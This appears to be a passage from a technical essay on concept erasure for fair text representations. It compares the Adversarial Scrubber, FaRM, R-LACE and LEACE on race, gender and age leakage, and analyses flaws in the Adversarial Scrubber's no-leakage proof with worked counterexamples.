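| Fine-tuned BERT, no scrubbing | 81.7 | 76.9 |
| AdS, encoder output $e$ | 69.7 | – |
| AdS, scrubber output $U$ | 58.2 | 72.9 |

Scrubbing lowered the attacker's F1 by 23.5 points and task performance by 4 points. About half of the reduction in the attacker's F1 had already occurred in the encoder, although the discriminator received only the scrubber's output.

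Two of the same researchers later put AdS and its results into a wider comparison. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, list how far each attacker's F1 was from that of always guessing the majority group. Each cell gives the value for fine-tuned BERT and then for AdS:

| Task and attribute | Attacker's distance from baseline | Description length | Task F1 |
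|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL sentiment, race | 18.4 → 5.2 | 176.2 → 290.6 | 76.9 → 72.9 |
| DIAL mention, race | 28.7 → 21.7 | 199.2 → 270.3 | 81.7 → 81.1 |
| PAN16 mention, gender | 15.1 → 4.9 | 267.6 → 313.9 | 89.7 → 89.7 |
| PAN16 mention, age | 7.4 → 1.1 | 295.4 → 315.1 | 89.3 → 89.2 |
| Biographies, gender | 8.3 → 3.1 | 448.9 → 449.5 | 99.9 → 99.9 |

The PAN16 results are the most encouraging, since most of the attackers' advantage over the baseline disappeared with almost no loss in task performance. The clear failure is the mention task on DIAL, where attackers still predicted race 21.7 points above the baseline. Description length rose by more than a third on that task, which would have looked like a big improvement on its own.

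### Hiding two attributes at once

On PAN16, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi also compared methods for hiding age and gender together. Their attackers predicted each attribute separately and then the combined group, such as older men:

| | Age | Gender | Combined group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 14.9 | 16.5 | 20.7 |
| AdS | 2.2 | 1.6 | 9.1 |

Prediction of each attribute on its own was nearly back to the baseline, but prediction of the combination wasn't. Hiding two attributes separately doesn't hide the pair, as in the first section's example, where $U$ was independent of each of two fair coins but not of the pair. If the coins stand for age and gender, a discriminator for either attribute would do no better than chance, yet $U$ rules out two of the four combined groups. Protecting the combined groups requires a discriminator that predicts them directly.

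The description lengths from this experiment are harder to use. For AdS, the reported length is 118.5 for the combined groups but 230.9 for gender alone. The combined group determines the gender, so its code should be at least about as long as the code for gender. The two numbers are probably on different scales.

### An attacker below the baseline

For race in the sentiment task, the 5.2 in the comparison is how far the attacker on $U$ fell below the baseline of always guessing the majority group. The unscrubbed model's F1 of 81.7 was 18.4 points above that baseline, which puts the baseline at about 63.3, and the attacker on $U$ scored 58.2.

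This might seem like even better news, but it doesn't show that the race information is gone. The groups in this dataset are unequal, at 63% and 37% according to Akbari and colleagues. Suppose an attacker correctly identifies 55% of the larger group and 64% of the smaller one. Its accuracy is

$$0.63 \times 0.55 + 0.37 \times 0.64 = 0.583$$

which is well below the 63% it would get by ignoring $U$. But its guesses clearly depend on the true group, with an inference advantage of 0.19. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two groups' rates, would be 59.5% instead of 50% and would reveal the leak. *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization* (2024) uses balanced accuracy for its attackers for this reason.

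The task classifier's decisions are direct evidence that $U$ leaks race here. The classifier receives only $U$, so its decisions couldn't differ between the groups if $U$ were independent of race. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi also measured demographic parity, summing the difference between the groups over both sentiment labels, which gives twice the parity gap. Their figure rose from 0.30 without scrubbing to 0.43 with AdS, so the parity gap grew from 15 to about 21 percentage points. By Pinsker's inequality, the 21-point gap requires at least 0.02 nats of leakage.

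The attacker meant to detect race did worse than the baseline, but the sentiment classifier still had a 21-point gap between the groups. The scrubbed model was also less fair than the original by this measure.

The same problem occurs with the biographies, where the classifier identifies the profession almost perfectly and its predictions differ between men and women by 0.45 in total across the professions. Someone who sees only the predicted profession therefore has an inference advantage of about 0.22 for gender. Adversarial training could not remove this advantage without making the profession predictions worse.

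### How strong was the test?

The attackers in these experiments were weak. Akbari and colleagues note that earlier work, including AdS, relied on the default neural network in the library scikit-learn. They used ten attackers of their own, made up of three networks with two hidden layers of 128 units and seven support vector machines (SVMs), which are classifiers that can draw very irregular boundaries between groups.

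They did the extra work because neural-network attackers had performed at chance on one of their own encoders, which would normally count as success. An SVM on the same representation reached about 80% accuracy. After they reduced the number of dimensions, the networks did about as well as the SVM. The representation had contained the information all along, but the networks had failed to learn it.

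The description lengths have the same weakness, because they also come from training an attacker. They also measure how well the attacker compresses the labels of the training set. The scrubber could adapt to those examples, so representations of new people may leak more about the protected attribute. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, the race attacker did better on tweets that were not used to train the encoder.

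Balanced data, such as the DIAL mention tweets, makes the task easier as well. Real data is often less convenient. Akbari and colleagues tested their own eraser on versions of the DIAL sentiment data with different amounts of correlation between race and sentiment, and recorded the sentiment accuracy once race accuracy had fallen to 55%:

| Makeup of each sentiment class | Sentiment accuracy, original | After erasure |
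|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 80/20, reversed between classes | 72.4% | 57.8% |

This was a different method on a different encoder, but there's no obvious reason why AdS would avoid the same trade-off. When the attribute predicts the label, we shouldn't expect little leakage with no loss in task performance, as on PAN16.

### What later comparisons found

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi had moved away from adversarial training by 2022, partly because such networks are hard to train. Their replacement, FaRM, has no discriminator and makes the groups overlap by spreading out the representations within each group while keeping the whole set compact. On both DIAL tasks, the default scikit-learn attacker predicted race from FaRM's representations to within 0.3 points of the baseline. On the biographies, however, FaRM leaked more information about gender than AdS.

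AdS and FaRM were both among the five earlier methods that Akbari and colleagues tested on fine-tuned BERT. The last column below sets their result for the *best* of the five beside the earlier scores, so neither method did better than this. The first two columns are differences in F1 and the last is in accuracy:

| | AdS, default attacker | FaRM, default attacker | Best earlier method, strongest of ten attackers |
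|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL sentiment, race | 5.2 below baseline | 0.2 | 13 above |
| DIAL mention, race | 21.7 | 0.3 | 12 above |
| Biographies, gender | 3.1 | 7.4 | 14 above |

FaRM's results on DIAL went from near-zero scores in the earlier tests to a lead of at least 12 points for the attacker. The two papers also differ in their training runs and metric, so the change in attackers may not explain the whole difference. The difference is still large, and FaRM had looked much safer than AdS in the earlier tests.

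*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) still describes adversarial erasure as often incomplete, with optimisation that can be unstable. The AdS experiments support the claim that it usually makes the attribute harder for a small network to extract, often with little loss in task performance, but not that it removes the attribute completely. For race on DIAL, the classifier's own predictions rule out complete removal.

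## The Adversarial Scrubber's no-leakage proof, step by step

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues gave a proof that, under certain conditions, the Adversarial Scrubber (AdS) converges to a representation with no information about the protected attribute. In their experiments, however, attackers could still predict race from its output. The experiments broke some of those conditions, but the proof also contains a mistake, because a small example meets the conditions and still leaks information about the protected attribute.

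### Three propositions and a chain of inequalities

Write $\theta$ for the combined weights of the encoder and scrubber, $\phi$ for the discriminator's weights, and $L(\theta,\phi)$ for the discriminator's expected cross-entropy loss. In this notation, the argument has three parts:

- Proposition 1: lowering the scrubber's loss is equivalent to raising the discriminator's loss.
- Proposition 2: suppose that $L$ is convex in $\phi$ and continuously differentiable, and that training converges to $\theta^*$ and $\phi^*$. Suppose also that some weights $\theta_0$ leave $U$ with no information about $Z$ (a scrubber that always outputs zero would do), and that $\phi_0$ is the discriminator's best choice in that case. Then $L(\theta^*,\phi^*) = L(\theta^*,\phi_0)$.
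- Proposition 3: if the discriminator is also strong enough to predict $Z$ from $U$ as well as anything can, then $U$ has no information about $Z$ after convergence.

Proposition 2 means that access to $U$ does not lower the discriminator's minimum loss. That minimum is $H(Z)$, the loss of the prior predictor, which does not use $U$.

The proof of Proposition 2 uses the same chain as the 2018 proof for adversarial debiasing by Zhang and colleagues:

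$$L(\theta^*,\phi_0) \ \ge\ L(\theta^*,\phi^*) \ \ge\ L(\theta_0,\phi^*) \ \ge\ L(\theta_0,\phi_0) \ =\ L(\theta^*,\phi_0)$$

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. The two proofs justify only one step differently:

| Step | Adversarial debiasing | Adversarial Scrubber |
|---|---|---|
| $L(\theta^*,\phi_0) \ge L(\theta^*,\phi^*)$ | The discriminator has converged and $L$ is convex in $\phi$ | Same |
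| $L(\theta^*,\phi^*) \ge L(\theta_0,\phi^*)$ | The predictor has converged and $L$ is concave in $\theta$ | Proposition 1 |
| $L(\theta_0,\phi^*) \ge L(\theta_0,\phi_0)$ | $\phi_0$ is best when there is no information | Same |
| $L(\theta_0,\phi_0) = L(\theta^*,\phi_0)$ | $\phi_0$ ignores its input | Same |

Concavity in $\theta$ is the least plausible assumption in the 2018 proof, since even tiny networks violate it. Replacing that assumption would be an improvement if Proposition 1 were true.

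Proposition 3 then follows by contradiction. If $U$ contained information about $Z$, a strong enough discriminator would reach a loss below $H(Z)$, which Proposition 2 rules out.

### Higher entropy can mean a better discriminator

Suppose the discriminator gives a person's true group a probability of 0.1, and the scrubber changes $U$ to raise this to 0.5. The entropy of the discriminator's output rises from 0.325 to 0.693, which the entropy loss rewards. But the discriminator's loss falls from 2.303 to 0.693 because its prediction is now less wrong, so Proposition 1 is false for the entropy loss.

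Adding the δ-loss with equal weight doesn't fix this. The part of the scrubber's loss that concerns $Z$ is then $p - H(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the true group. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.27 lowers that part from −0.225 to −0.313 and the discriminator's loss from 2.303 to 1.31.

For a single person, the δ-loss on its own behaves as Proposition 1 requires (leaving out the Gumbel noise), because it falls exactly when $p$ falls. It may not when averaged over several people. Suppose the discriminator gives two people's true groups probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The average δ-loss is 0.50 and the discriminator's average loss is 2.31. If the scrubber moves both probabilities to 0.45, the average δ-loss falls to 0.45, but the discriminator's average loss also falls, to 0.80.

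With three groups, the entropy of the discriminator's output can change while its loss stays the same. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* compares the outputs (0.33, 0.17, 0.50) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) for a person in the first group. The discriminator's loss is about 1.1 for both, but only the second output has the maximum entropy. The paper argues for the entropy loss on the grounds that gradient reversal doesn't distinguish between the two outputs. This difference is also a reason not to call the two losses equivalent.

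As the previous section explained, raising the entropy would also raise the discriminator's loss if the discriminator returned to its best response after every scrubber step. This weaker claim does not apply to AdS, because its discriminator takes only a gradient step between scrubber steps.

The entropy loss can still be a good choice in practice. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* reports that replacing the ordinary adversarial loss with the entropy loss in Xie and colleagues' lighting experiment cut the attacker's accuracy from 57% to 40%. Accuracy at recognising the person stayed at 89%.

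### The task loss can pay for leakage

Proposition 1 would still fail even with a perfect loss for hiding $Z$, because the scrubber's loss also includes the task loss. The total can fall because the task loss falls, even while the discriminator gets better at predicting $Z$.

This happens in the earlier example where the task label and the protected attribute are each balanced and agree for 80% of people. Let $U$ be a single bit, and switch off the δ-loss, which backfires for binary attributes anyway. The encoder passes $Y$ on, the task classifier reads it from $U$, and the discriminator outputs the true posterior, 0.8 for the likelier group. Now compare this with a constant $U$, keeping the discriminator fixed:

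| | $Y$ passed on ($\theta^*$) | Constant $U$ ($\theta_0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss | 0 | 0.693 |
| Entropy of the discriminator's output | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Discriminator's loss | 0.500 | 0.916 |

The 0.916 arises because the discriminator still gives one group a probability of 0.8 when each group makes up half the population:

$$-\tfrac12\ln 0.8 - \tfrac12\ln 0.2 = 0.916$$

Passing $Y$ on lowers the scrubber's loss by 0.693, and all of that reduction comes from the task loss. It also lowers the discriminator's loss by 0.416, contrary to Proposition 1. The second inequality in the chain fails, since it would require $0.500 \ge 0.916$. Choosing a different no-information state wouldn't help, because no discriminator can achieve a loss below $H(Z) = 0.693$ when $U$ is uninformative.

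This is a counterexample to Proposition 2 itself. The loss of a logistic discriminator is convex in its weights, and both no-information settings exist. Training that reaches this point stays there because the discriminator already has its best response and the other networks can't improve, even if they change together. The task loss is already zero, and either value of $U$ gives the same entropy. Yet Proposition 2 would require 0.500 to equal 0.693. The discriminator is also as strong as Proposition 3 requires, but $U$ still leaks 0.193 nats. Raising $\lambda_1$, the weight on the entropy loss, doesn't remove this equilibrium because the entropy is the same whatever the encoder does.

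Zhang and colleagues included a projection term in their update partly to prevent such compromises with the task. The AdS update has no equivalent.

The conflict between task and attribute can be much larger than in this example. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* includes an experiment on CIFAR-100, whose 100 image classes form 20 superclasses of five classes each. The task is to identify the superclass while hiding the class. The paper describes the ideal result as 100% accuracy on the task and 1% for the attacker, but anyone who knows the superclass can guess the class with 20% accuracy. Perfect task accuracy therefore implies a leakage of at least $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ nats, out of a possible 4.6.

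Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, use a variant of the entropy loss on CIFAR-100 and report 82% task accuracy and 16% attacker accuracy. An attacker who took the predicted superclass and picked one of its five classes at random would be right about $0.82/5 = 16.4\%$ of the time. So their method may have hidden nearly everything it could at that level of task accuracy, although the attacker's accuracy is still far above the 1% expected from guessing among all 100 classes.

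### The best guess without information

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues describe $\phi_0$ as a discriminator that always predicts the majority group. That's the best choice for accuracy, but the discriminator minimises cross-entropy. Suppose 60% of people are in group 1, and a discriminator that ignores $U$ gives group 1 a probability $q$. Its expected loss is

$$-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.6/q = 0.4/(1-q)$, so the best choice is $q = 0.6$:

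| Probability given to the larger group | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 (prior predictor) | 0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 |
| 1 | infinite |

If $\phi_0$ gave the majority group a probability of 0.99, the third step of the chain would fail. A discriminator that had converged to the prior would have a loss of 0.673, but the step would require a loss of at least 1.848. Making $\phi_0$ the prior predictor easily fixes this error.

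The fix also has to set the discriminator's weights on $U$ in $\phi_0$ to zero, because otherwise the loss would change with $\theta$ and the last step of the chain would fail. Optimality doesn't guarantee this, because if the scrubber outputs zero for everyone, the weights on $U$ multiply zero, and any weights are optimal as long as the constant terms are right.

Klein and Nabi describe the entropy loss as pushing the discriminator towards a uniform distribution. With a 60/40 attribute, predicting 50/50 for everyone gives the discriminator a loss of 0.693, which is worse than the prior predictor's. If training ends there, the discriminator hasn't reached its best response, so its failure is weak evidence about $U$. A developer might easily mistake this for complete success, because the entropy is at its maximum.

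### A discriminator that is both convex and strong

Proposition 2 requires the loss to be convex in the discriminator's weights, which holds for the AdS discriminator because it has a single layer. With a hidden layer, convexity generally fails. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, gives a second set of weights with the same loss. If the loss were convex, it would be no higher at the average of the two sets, but averaging makes the two units identical, so the discriminator effectively has one fewer hidden unit.

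Proposition 3 requires a discriminator that can detect any dependence between $U$ and $Z$, and a single layer often can't. Let $U$ consist of two independent fair coins, each $-1$ or $+1$, and let $Z$ record whether they match. The product of the two numbers determines $Z$, so the leakage is the full 0.693 nats. But the average of $U$ is $(0,0)$ for both values of $Z$, so a single-layer discriminator can do no better than ignore $U$, which gives a loss of 0.693. Every term in the chain equals 0.693, and Proposition 2's conclusion is true. Proposition 3 doesn't apply, but you couldn't tell that from the discriminator's training.

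The two requirements are compatible in principle. A lookup table with separate adjustable scores for each value of $U$ has a convex loss and can represent any posterior with no zero probabilities. For a one-bit $U$, a logistic discriminator is such a table, which is why the 80% example satisfies both requirements. But the representations in the AdS experiments are long vectors, and two texts rarely produce the same one. A table for these would memorise the training examples and couldn't make useful predictions for new ones.

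*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* points to the same two weaknesses to explain why its attacker succeeded after adversarial training. The paper notes that adversarial training doesn't guarantee removal, especially when the discriminator has limited capacity or an attribute is correlated with the prediction target.

### Convergence, and where training starts

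Proposition 2 assumes that training converges, without giving a reason to expect it. Zhang and colleagues made the same assumption, and wrote that their training was "often touchy" and diverged quickly with the wrong settings. Klein and Nabi write that the predictor and the discriminator often learn at different speeds, which makes the result less private.

The entropy loss does help with convergence. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* studied a game in which the encoder, predictor and discriminator have one weight each. With the predictor's weight fixed at zero, the ordinary adversarial loss made the encoder's and discriminator's weights rotate around the stationary point, while the entropy loss made them converge. But all four training examples had the same input, so the representation couldn't have leaked anything in either case.

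The two-weight model from the section on gradient reversal can leak, so it's a better test. There, $U = aZ$, and the discriminator's weight is $w$. It gives everyone's true group the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-aw})$. If the encoder now maximises the entropy of the discriminator's output, with $\lambda_1 = 1$, the continuous training path follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = a(1-p), \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = -a\,w^2\,p(1-p)$$

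Starting from $a = 1$ and $w = 0$, the weights no longer circle. The discriminator's weight settles near 1.7, and $a$ shrinks towards zero, eventually halving about once per unit of time. The discriminator's loss approaches 0.693. The limit $a = 0$ is an equilibrium with no leakage, in agreement with the propositions.

But $a$ never reaches zero, and any nonzero $a$ reveals $Z$ completely. So the leakage stays at 0.693 nats throughout training and is zero only in the limit. A theorem about the limit can be true without bounding the leakage of the network a developer releases.

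Training also doesn't start where the proof would need it to. Proposition 1 is about the effect of lowering the scrubber's loss. To derive $L(\theta^*,\phi^*) \ge L(\theta_0,\phi^*)$ from it, we'd need a series of scrubber updates that leads from the no-information weights $\theta_0$ to $\theta^*$ and raises the discriminator's loss along the way. But AdS starts from pretrained BERT, which already encodes a lot about $Z$, and may never pass through a no-information state. Even if Proposition 1 were true, it would only let us compare the end of training with pretrained BERT. Most of the AdS results do show that the attribute is harder to predict than it was from BERT, but that is much weaker than showing that the attribute is gone.

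### A version of the theorem that holds

We can repair the result by dropping Proposition 1 and assuming directly what the chain was meant to establish.

Let $\mathcal V$ be a class of discriminators that includes the prior predictor. Suppose the discriminator is a best response to $U$ within $\mathcal V$, so that no member of the class has a lower expected loss over the population, and suppose its loss is $H(Z)$. Then:

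1. $U$ is guarded against $\mathcal V$.
2. If $\mathcal V$ also contains the true posterior $p(z|u)$, then $U$ and $Z$ are independent.

The first part follows from the definitions. The best member of $\mathcal V$ has a loss of at least $H(Z)$, which is the prior predictor's loss, so no member predicts $Z$ better than the prior predictor.

The second part uses the result from the first section that the true posterior has the lowest loss of any discriminator, $H(Z|U)$. If the posterior is in the discriminator class, the best response also has loss $H(Z|U)$. By assumption this loss equals $H(Z)$, so $I(U;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z|U) = 0$, and $U$ and $Z$ are independent.

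The second part is essentially Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 2, with $U$ in place of the prediction. They already note that a similar argument works for discriminators from a limited set.

The theorem requires the discriminator to be at its best response, but the encoder doesn't have to be at its own, and it need not have been trained adversarially. To apply the theorem, a developer has to show that the discriminator's loss is $H(Z)$ and that no better discriminator exists. Even a complete equilibrium isn't enough without the condition on the loss, as the 80% example shows.

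If the class includes the prior predictor, the best loss can't exceed $H(Z)$, so a discriminator whose population loss is above $H(Z)$ can't be at its best response. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build a similar condition into their definition of a predictor class and call it "optional ignorance". A network usually satisfies it, because setting some of its weights to zero makes it ignore the input.

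### Guarded against a class is weaker than independent

Xu and colleagues measure information relative to a class of predictors. Their $\mathcal V$-information is how far the best loss in the class falls when its members can use $U$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(U \to Z) = H(Z) - \inf_{q\in\mathcal V} L(q)$$

This form of $\mathcal V$-information assumes that the class contains the prior predictor. $\mathcal V$-information equals the mutual information when the class contains every possible predictor. The first part of the repaired theorem is that $I_{\mathcal V}(U \to Z) = 0$. An appendix to *LEACE* (2023), a paper on linear erasure, credits earlier work by Ravfogel and colleagues with a graded definition based on the same idea. Under that definition, a representation is ε-guarded if its $\mathcal V$-information is below ε.

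Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between mutual information and $\mathcal V$-information with an encrypted message. The ciphertext contains all the information in the plain text, but a language model that can't decrypt it can't use that information. Once someone decrypts the message, the same model can use it. Processing can therefore increase $\mathcal V$-information, although it can never increase mutual information.

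This limits what a developer can promise after training against a weak discriminator. In the example with two coins, $U$ is guarded against every single-layer discriminator. But if a later network multiplies the two numbers for some other task, a single-layer classifier can recover $Z$ from that network's hidden layer. Later processing can therefore undo guardedness against a limited class of discriminators, but it can't undo independence unless it brings in new information about $Z$.

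### When the loss is only close to the target

In practice, the loss is never exactly $H(Z)$. If the class contains the true posterior and the best loss is $H(Z) - \varepsilon$, the leakage is exactly ε nats:

$$I(U;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z|U) = H(Z) - \big(H(Z) - \varepsilon\big) = \varepsilon$$

If the class doesn't contain the posterior, ε is only a lower bound on the leakage, and the true leakage is larger by the discriminator's average divergence from the posterior. The same applies if training doesn't find the best member of the class. If we knew that the discriminator's loss was within κ of the lowest possible, the leakage would be at most $\varepsilon + \kappa$, but a training curve shows only ε.

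*Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) attributes some of the error of adversarial methods to this shortfall and suggests reducing it by training the discriminator longer. This is sensible, but the tweet experiments and the two-coin example suggest it won't always be enough.

A small ε can also look more reassuring than it is. Zhao and colleagues turn conditional entropy into a minimum error rate for any attacker who has only $U$. With $H$ for the conditional entropy $H(Z|U)$ in bits, their Theorem 3.1 states that the error is at least

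$$\frac{H}{2\log_2(6/H)}$$

This formula is loose. When a balanced attribute is independent of $U$, $H$ is 1 bit and the guaranteed error is only 19%, though the true figure is 50%. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a sharper limit. For a binary attribute, an attacker with error rate $e$ must satisfy $h(e) \ge H(Z|U)$, where $h(e)$ is the entropy of a split between $e$ and $1-e$. For a balanced attribute this gives:

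| Best possible loss | Leakage | Highest possible attacker accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.693 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.692 | 0.001 | 52% |
| 0.683 | 0.01 | 57% |
| 0.593 | 0.1 | 72% |
| 0.500 | 0.193 | 80% |

A loss of 0.683 would be hard to distinguish from 0.693 on a noisy training curve, but it allows an attacker to be right 57% of the time. The loss is also an average, so it can be this close to 0.693 even when some people are completely exposed. If $U$ reveals the attribute of 1.4% of people with certainty and nothing about anyone else, the leakage is again 0.01 nats.

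Another limitation is that the theorem describes the population, while a developer has only a sample. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how far $\mathcal V$-information estimated from a sample can be from its population value. With 10,000 examples and a class containing only discriminators whose predicted probabilities stay between 10% and 90%, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.125 nats plus a term that grows with the complexity of the class. Reducing the 0.125 to 0.01 would take about 1.6 million examples. The bound covers the worst case, so the actual error may be much smaller. But 10,000 examples aren't nearly enough if the argument for releasing $U$ depends on this bound.

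### What the proof gets right

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues were right to ask when a discriminator's failure shows that the information is gone. Proving only that AdS fools its own discriminator would have been easier, but it wouldn't protect anyone. Proposition 3 includes the two conditions that matter, which are that the discriminator is strong enough to find any dependence and that its loss is no lower than it could achieve without $U$. The proposition's conclusion is correct if both are assumed, but the claim that training achieves the second is mistaken.

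In the slides for their 2021 talk, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues list zero leakage as a requirement for a fair representation, and end by advising caution in using systems like AdS in the real world.

Later papers still aim for zero leakage but don't argue that adversarial training achieves it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, whose first author also led the AdS paper, defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information and gives conditions under which it's possible. One sufficient condition, as in the earlier result by Asoodeh and colleagues, is that there are more possible inputs than groups.

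*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* trains an encoder alongside a decoder that reconstructs the input from $U$ and $Z$. The paper proves that if $U$ is independent of $Z$ and the reconstruction is perfect, $U$ retains $H(X|Z)$ of information about the input, the most that any representation independent of $Z$ can retain in its setting. It assumes that everything worth keeping in the input is independent of $Z$, which is often untrue of real data. The paper states that its guarantees describe representations that meet these conditions and don't show that training will find one.

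## Linear and kernel erasers: a guarantee only as wide as the class of attackers

The repaired theorem requires a discriminator at its best response, which is hard to confirm for a neural network. It's much easier to confirm for a linear discriminator, and several methods take advantage of this. They also skip the joint training and edit vectors that a pretrained model has already computed, so here $X$ is the original vector and $U$ is the edited one.

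### A game over projections

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, gave the eraser a single kind of move. It chooses a projection matrix $P$, which deletes up to $k$ directions from every vector and leaves the perpendicular directions alone. The discriminator chooses weights $w$ and predicts $Z$ from what is left:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{P}\ \sum_n \ell\big(z_n,\, w^\top P x_n\big)$$

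The eraser has no task to serve. Only the limit on $k$ stops it from deleting everything.

With cross-entropy as the loss, and a constant term so that the discriminator can output the prior, every equilibrium of this game rules out linear leakage:

1. The eraser can always delete the direction $w$ that the discriminator is using. The discriminator's output is then the same for everyone, so its loss is at least $H(Z)$. At an equilibrium the eraser can't gain by switching, so the loss there must already be at least $H(Z)$.
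2. The discriminator can always set $w = 0$ and predict the prior, so its loss is at most $H(Z)$.
3. The loss is therefore exactly $H(Z)$. Since the discriminator is at its best response, no linear classifier does better.

The first step is the one that failed for the Adversarial Scrubber, where the task loss could pay for leakage.

Ravfogel and colleagues derive the equilibrium exactly for linear regression. The eraser deletes the direction of the covariance between $X$ and $Z$, and the regression can then do no better than predict the mean. They found no such formula for logistic regression, so their method, R-LACE, widens the eraser's choice to all symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to a fixed total, then alternates gradient steps between the eraser and the classifier.

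Even after this relaxation, the logistic loss is convex in $P$ when the discriminator is fixed, so the eraser is maximising a convex function. The game is therefore not convex–concave, as Ravfogel and colleagues say it is, and may lack the good behaviour usual in such games. Adversarial debiasing had the same problem. The relaxed matrices also need rounding to a true projection at the end. A matrix that only halves the component along a direction removes no information, because a new classifier can double its weight on that direction.

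### LEACE: equal means and a closed formula

*LEACE* removes the need for an adversarial game. By its main theorem, $U$ is linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same mean representation, or equivalently, when every coordinate of $U$ has zero covariance with $Z$.

One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex loss is at least the loss at the average. A linear classifier's loss on a group is therefore at least what it would be if every member had the group's mean vector. If the groups have equal means, the classifier would then make the same prediction for everyone, so its actual loss can't be lower than that of a constant prediction.

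For the other direction, take two groups with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, and let $\pi$ be the share of people in group 1. Start from the prior predictor and give $U$ a small weight $w$. To first order, the cross-entropy changes by

$$-\pi(1-\pi)\, w^\top(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

If the means differ, a small step along the difference lowers the loss, so $U$ wasn't guarded.

The eraser then only has to make the means equal. For two groups, with $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ now taken from the original vectors, $\mu$ their overall mean and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, the paper's formula reduces to

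$$r(x) = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{+}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{+}\delta}$$

where $\Sigma^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse. In the general version, the eraser rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance, finds the part that correlates with $Z$, undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result. The paper proves that no other affine map (a linear map plus a constant) achieves linear guardedness with a smaller mean squared change to the vectors. This holds for every way of measuring distance that comes from an inner product.

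A two-number example shows the difference from earlier methods. Let $x_2$ be a standard normal variable that is independent of $Z$, and let $x_1$ be $x_2 + 1$ in one group and $x_2 - 1$ in the other, with equal group sizes. A linear classifier can read $Z$ perfectly from $x_1 - x_2$. An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, deletes the direction it used, and repeats:

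| Method | Output | Mean squared change | Means equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$, twice | 0.5 | No |
| INLP, two rounds | $(0, 0)$ | 3 | Yes |
| Delete the covariance direction | $(0, x_2)$ | 2 | Yes |
| LEACE | $(x_2, x_2)$ | 1 | Yes |

INLP first deletes $(1,-1)$, the best direction for prediction, but the means differ along another direction. It therefore needs a second round, which deletes the only direction left. Ravfogel and colleagues proved more generally, for regression, that INLP can delete more directions than necessary.

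In this example LEACE removes all the information about $Z$, because the two groups' distributions differ only by a shift. When the distributions also differ in shape, matching their means can still leave information about $Z$. And because LEACE estimates the means and covariances from a sample, the group means will match only approximately for new people.

### Equal means, complete leakage

Let $U$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability for people in group 0, and 0 for people in group 1. Both group means are 0, so $U$ is linearly guarded. But $U^2$ is 1 in group 0 and 0 in group 1, so it determines $Z$. With groups of equal size, the leakage is the full 0.693 nats.

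Even the protection against linear classifiers is limited, because the theorem covers convex losses such as cross-entropy, and accuracy isn't convex. The rule "group 0 if $U > 1/2$, otherwise group 1" is right for half of group 0 and all of group 1, so its accuracy is 75%. Logistic regression wouldn't find this rule, because its loss is lowest at $w = 0$.

The paper lists one more equivalent condition, that every linear classifier satisfies statistical parity. Parity here must mean equal average scores, because acceptance rates can still differ, as they did for the lender with a cut-off in the section on adversarial debiasing.

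*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that rankings can leak too. Suppose everyone in group 0 has $U = 0$, while in group 1 a quarter of people have $U = 3$ and the rest have $U = -1$. The means are equal, yet 75% of group 1 ranks below everyone in group 0.

Later processing can make $Z$ easier to recover. Suppose someone trains a three-class classifier on the original example, with scores $-U$, $0.5$ and $U$. All three scores are linear, but the highest score belongs to the first class when $U=-1$, the second when $U=0$ and the third when $U=1$, so the predicted class alone reveals $Z$. A hidden layer that computes $|U|$ would also expose $Z$, as the multiplication does in the two-coin example. *LEACE* includes a procedure called concept scrubbing, which applies the eraser at every layer of a network in turn. This restores equal means after each non-linear step, but it still guards each layer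 only against linear classifiers.

### A neural discriminator has limits too

A neural discriminator would find $U^2$ easily, but any network of limited size can miss large differences. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* for the discriminator in a GAN, which is trained to tell real examples from generated ones.

A discriminator of limited size can fail to distinguish a distribution from a copy that contains only $m$ points drawn from it, each equally likely. If the discriminator has $p$ parameters and $m$ is at least about $p/\varepsilon^2$ (times a constant and a logarithmic factor), then with high probability no setting of its weights separates the two by more than $\varepsilon$. More examples don't help, because the limit is the discriminator's size. This holds for bounded losses with bounded slope, including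 a slightly modified logarithmic loss.

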